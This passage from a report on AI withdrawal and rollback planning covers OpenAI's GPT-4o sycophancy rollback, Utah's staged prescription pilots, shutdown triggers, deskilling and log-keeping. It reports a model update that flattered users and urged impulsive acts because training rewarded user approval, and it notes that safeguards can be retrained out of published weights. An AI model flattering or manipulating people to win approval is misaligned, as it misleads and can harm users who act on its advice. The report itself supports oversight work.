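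Officials might be slower to suspend a system if they could not restart it on their own authority. In the child-welfare case, for example, a reviewer who takes six months over a sound tool may leave children at greater risk in the meantime. A deadline for the reviewer would reduce this problem, and so would letting the agency restart the system for a random share of cases during the review. Requiring an outside reviewer's approval would still have helped in Australia in 2017, when Human Services restarted the suspended parts of Robodebt on its own authority. A reviewer with access to both departments' files could have asked for the 2014 legal advice before allowing the restart.

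## What developers and deployers should keep ready

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. Within five days the company had returned everyone to the earlier version. Even when a regulator or court orders a withdrawal, an organisation can carry it out that quickly only if it has prepared.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault arose in a stage of training in which the model writes answers, software scores them on several measures, and the model learns to write answers that score well. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had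 each looked useful alone, but together weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery.

Suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a doubtful business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main measure has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.54. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

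Before its release, the update generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response. People tend to like flattery, so asking whether users liked the model was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

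OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm while they prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

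OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems such as deception or an unreliable personality can block a launch even if the figures look good. It also said it would test specifically for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI could act fast because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. The update was also so new that few people had probably come to depend on it. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short-lived fault could affect many of them. The company's list of changes includes nothing for people who had already acted on the model's advice.

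### Users who wanted the old model back

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether proved much harder. Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) records that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no notice period. Users protested, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

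Many of the protesters valued the model for reasons other than work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 per cent said they depended on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they explain why some people objected but not how many users felt the same way.

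Users' attachment to a model makes it hard to decide when to withdraw it. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so the people most upset by losing it may include some who most needed a safer model. Unless the danger is urgent, a developer can reduce the shock by announcing a withdrawal date and letting people use both the old and new models until then.

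On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that percentage covers all users, it understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Fifteen days was also short notice, though business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April.

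The protests continued into 2026. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu argues that a technically newer version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for users. A deployer whose staff have built their working habits around a model has the same problem.

### Earlier versions

To return to an earlier version, an organisation needs a copy of the model and the instructions, thresholds and connecting software that the model used. The old version may also be out of date. If the law raised the savings limit for housing support in April, the February version of the benefits office's payment calculator would refuse people who now qualify. The organisation should therefore restore the old version on a test machine after every major change and run recent cases through it.

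A deployer that rents a model can go back only to versions its supplier still offers. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to offer an improved GPT-4o as a dated version, which stays the same after release. According to Wu, it had not done so by August 2026, and the newest dated version was from November 2024. OpenAI had offered the improved model to programmers under a name ending in "latest", but removed it in February 2026, leaving customers who had built products on it with no exact copy to return to.

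### Staged release in Utah

In a staged release, an organisation first lets a system handle a few cases under close supervision, then relaxes the supervision as evidence builds up. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore.

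In October Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

These stages limit how many people an early fault can reach, and each new class of drug gets its own checks. But a first stage with no mistakes is weaker evidence than it may seem. If physicians find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or 120 mistakes in the next 10,000 renewals. For 100 patients, the equivalent rate is 3 per cent.

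The later sampling also catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault has affected 30 patients, a 10 per cent sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has affected five, the chance is 41 per cent. Reviewers should therefore supplement the random sample with cases they have reason to worry about, such as patients who take several drugs.

Doctors have doubts about the Doctronic programme. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the pilots Utah added in October could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. With fewer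 outside checks, the stages of review matter more, and a set number of errors should bring back full review. Otherwise a system that has passed its first few hundred cases can keep running without full review even if it later gets worse.

### Triggers and the person who acts on them

Monitoring leads to a withdrawal only if someone has decided in advance what result would require one. A written trigger should state the measure, the threshold, the minimum number of cases, and who must act and by when. The benefits office's fraud score normally flags 5 per cent of claimants, and 76 per cent of those flags are wrong. The office could require a suspension if the score flags more than 10 per cent of any group of at least 200 claimants and more than 80 per cent of those flags prove wrong.

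Such a trigger can be slow, because investigators may need weeks to establish that a flag was wrong. A second trigger could use complaints, which arrive sooner. For example, five complaints in a fortnight with the same apparent cause could require the office to stop withholding payments because of the score until someone has investigated the cause.

Triggers that are too sensitive also fail. Suppose the office checks 20 groups every week, and each check has a one in 20 chance of raising a false alarm. Staff will get about one false alarm a week and soon learn to ignore the alarms. The office can reserve automatic suspension for large differences and have an analyst look at smaller ones the same day. It should also record who changes a trigger and why, since an official under pressure can quietly raise the threshold after the system has crossed it.

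The office needs a named person with the authority and technical access to stop the system, and a deputy for when that person is away. OpenAI's staff recognised the fault in their system on a Sunday, and the export order against Claude reached Anthropic on a Friday evening. If the only manager who can approve a shutdown works only on weekdays, a fault could continue for two more days.

A manager who has the authority to suspend a system may not use it if they expect a reprimand for a false alarm. The office should promise in writing that nobody will face discipline for suspending a system in good faith, and its senior managers will have to keep that promise the first time someone stops a system that was working properly. The manager should also practise switching the system off, because an untested off switch may need a password that only the supplier has, or may stop the payments along with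 the score.

### Staff who have lost practice

A fallback to human judgement needs enough staff who can still do the work. Even if an organisation can lawfully go back to human judgement, which Arkansas said it could not do, staff who have worked alongside an AI system may have become worse at working without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In a trial there, the tool was switched on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

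The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help may become less motivated and less focused without it.

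The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

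Another result in the study somewhat supports his doubts. When doctors used the AI tool, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. If the tool helps, something else, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection for everyone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also did not change significantly.

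A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before they used AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The less experienced doctors had a higher rate with AI, and after its removal they did no worse than before they used it.

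The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may wear off after the tool is gone. If so, an organisation should expect its fallback to perform worst soon after a shutdown. But the Norwegian trial was small, and its result for experienced doctors does not rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

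Neither study covers office work, where the loss of skill is probably slower and has more to do with people leaving. A benefits investigator who has spent two years checking the claims that a score flags may never have learned to choose a case. The office can protect the skill by having investigators regularly select claims without seeing the score. It should also compare the number of trained people it has with the number it would need if it withdrew the system.

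### Contracts

An office that rents its system should also have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing or retiring a model, and that lets the office stop using the system at once without a penalty. The contract should entitle the office to its data and logs in a form that another supplier can read, and to the current supplier's help in investigating a fault.

Deployers may get less notice of a model's retirement than the supplier's policy suggests. OpenAI promises programmers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, three months later. If the Home Office's asylum tools use GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard service, the department will have to test a replacement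 quickly.

When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, custom assistants built on it moved to newer models automatically, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This keeps the service running, but it can hide the fact that an office might be giving claimants answers from a model nobody there has tested. OpenAI advises programmers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. An office can do this only if it has kept a set of test questions with answers it knows are right.

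Contract terms would not have stopped the US government from ordering agencies to remove Claude. An office that relies on a rented model for important work should therefore have a second supplier or a manual process that it has tried out.

### Logs for remediation

To correct past decisions, an organisation has to know which ones the faulty version affected. A log that records only the product's name and the date cannot reliably show this. Over a few days in April 2025, for example, "GPT-4o" could mean the old version, the update that flattered users, or that update with new instructions.

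For each claim, the benefits office should record the exact version of the score, the threshold, the data as they stood that day, the result, and what staff then did. If it keeps only the current data, it can't reproduce an old result, because the claimant may have moved or found work since then. For the chat assistant, it should also keep the instructions and the full answer, because the assistant's answers vary.

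With such a log, the office can run old claims through a corrected version of the score and compare the results. Suppose the faulty version flagged 130 claims and the corrected one flags 100, with 85 flagged by both. The 45 claims that only the faulty version flagged come first for remediation, because the fault probably caused those flags. The corrected version also flags 15 claims that the office had passed, but it would be unfair to start investigating those claimants only because the office had made a mistake. Some claimants among the 85 may also have been harmed, if the score delayed their payment and the investigation found nothing wrong.

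These records hold details of people's health, income and family that someone could steal or misuse. The office should limit who can read them, and should delete them once claimants can no longer appeal. If someone suspects a fault, it should stop deleting records immediately, because people may need them as evidence.

### Conditions for restarting

The conditions for restarting a system are easiest to agree on before it is suspended. During a suspension, managers with a growing backlog have a reason to accept weak evidence, and critics may demand proof of safety that no test could provide. The conditions should name the test, the required result and the person outside the team who will judge it.

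The test has to check that the harm has stopped, as well as that the repair was made. If the benefits office removes the income-gap feature, a programmer can confirm in minutes that it has gone. That doesn't show that the score has stopped flagging people just out of hospital, because another feature, such as a missed appointment, might pick out the same people. The office also needs a deadline for deciding whether to restart the system. Without one, a useful system could stay off because nobody wants to be responsible for restarting it.

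### Model weights that anyone can download

None of this lets a developer recall a model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers set during training that a neural network uses to produce its output. Anyone who downloads the file and has suitable computers can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own copy, publish a corrected version or cancel the licence, but existing copies will keep working. If OpenAI had published the weights of its April 2025 update, the rollback would have changed the model in ChatGPT but not the downloaded copies.

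People can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so the developer can't rely on them once the weights are public. This is a good reason to wait before publishing the weights. A developer can first offer the model for some months from its own servers, where it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if a serious fault appears.

For a deployer, the same permanence can be an advantage. An office with its own copy can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes, and no supplier can change it or retire it at short notice. The office can also switch off its copy immediately. But the developer may not know that the office has a copy, so the office may get no warning about a fault. It should put someone in charge of following the developer's notices and keep a list of everywhere it has installed the model.

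### What existing guidance covers

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed an early plan for developers, when most work on dangerous models concerned tests before release. They drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer could limit who uses a model, how much they use it or which features they can reach, and shut it down if that was not enough. They advised developers to keep control of access to their models, set up teams in advance to make these corrections, and make sure their terms with customers allowed the corrections. They excluded models with published weights, because developers would be largely unable to enforce such restrictions on them.

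Graduated restrictions are useful because a developer whose only options are full service and a shutdown will probably hesitate over both. OpenAI's change of instructions was an intermediate step. But the proposal was about catastrophic risks and the developers of the most advanced models, so it is little help to a welfare agency that needs to keep paying people.

Government guidance is more relevant to the agency's problem. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards body, recommends that organisations set up ways to disengage or deactivate a system that performs badly, and assign responsibility for doing so. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires contingency plans or backup systems for its higher-impact categories. Under both, each organisation decides how bad a fault must be before someone stops the system.

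The laboratories' rules are more specific about retirement dates than about the faults that would lead them to withdraw a model. OpenAI publishes notice periods for retirement, and its 2025 changes set out what should block a release, but neither gives an error rate at which OpenAI would withdraw a model. A deployer therefore has to write its own triggers for withdrawal and assume that its supplier may act on different ones.

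### A plan for a benefits office

Suppose the duty manager at the benefits office receives a fifth complaint from someone whom the fraud score flagged after a hospital stay. That meets the office's written trigger.

In the first hour, she switches off the score and changes the payment run so that it releases claims unless an investigator has objected. She doesn't need to decide whether the fault is real. She notes the time, saves the current version and threshold, stops the automatic deletion of logs, and tells the director, the help desk and the consultancy that supplied the score. She then checks a few claims to make sure payments are going through.

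By the end of the first day, the investigators have moved to the fallback. They check some claims at random and others that caseworkers refer. Six people can't do all the work that twenty once did, so the office accepts that it will miss some fraud for a while. The director releases payments that the office had withheld only because of the score. She publishes a short notice and asks the consultancy to warn other towns that use the same product. Someone also updates the chat assistant's instructions, because it may otherwise keep telling claimants about checks that have stopped.

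The office does the slower work over the following month. In the first week, investigators check 50 of the flagged claims to see whether the complaints point to a real fault. If they do, an analyst uses the log to find every claim the fault may have affected, and staff contact the claimants without waiting for them to complain. The office repays what it owes them and corrects their records so that a mistaken flag doesn't count against them later.

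Meanwhile, the consultancy repairs the score and runs it on new claims without showing anyone the results. On day 30 a reviewer from outside the fraud team compares those results with the written conditions. If the score passes, it restarts on a tenth of claims. If it fails, the office abandons it or publishes a reason for allowing more time.

Keeping this plan ready costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong. These invented figures assume that a full-time post costs $80,000:

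| Preparation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Six investigators each spend half a day a week choosing and checking claims without the score | $48,000 |
| Two practice shutdowns, each taking ten people a day | $7,000 |
| An agreement to borrow investigators from a neighbouring town | $10,000 |
| Storage for logs and earlier versions | $2,000 |
| Total | $67,000 |

The office saves $1.12 million a year by employing 14 fewer investigators, and the preparation costs about 6 per cent of that. It also reduces the cost of switching to the fallback, so the director can justify a suspension on weaker evidence. The largest item partly pays for itself, because investigators will find some fraud in those hours. They will also choose claims without the score, so the office can compare their results with the score's, which it would need to do anyway to know whether the score is worth keeping.
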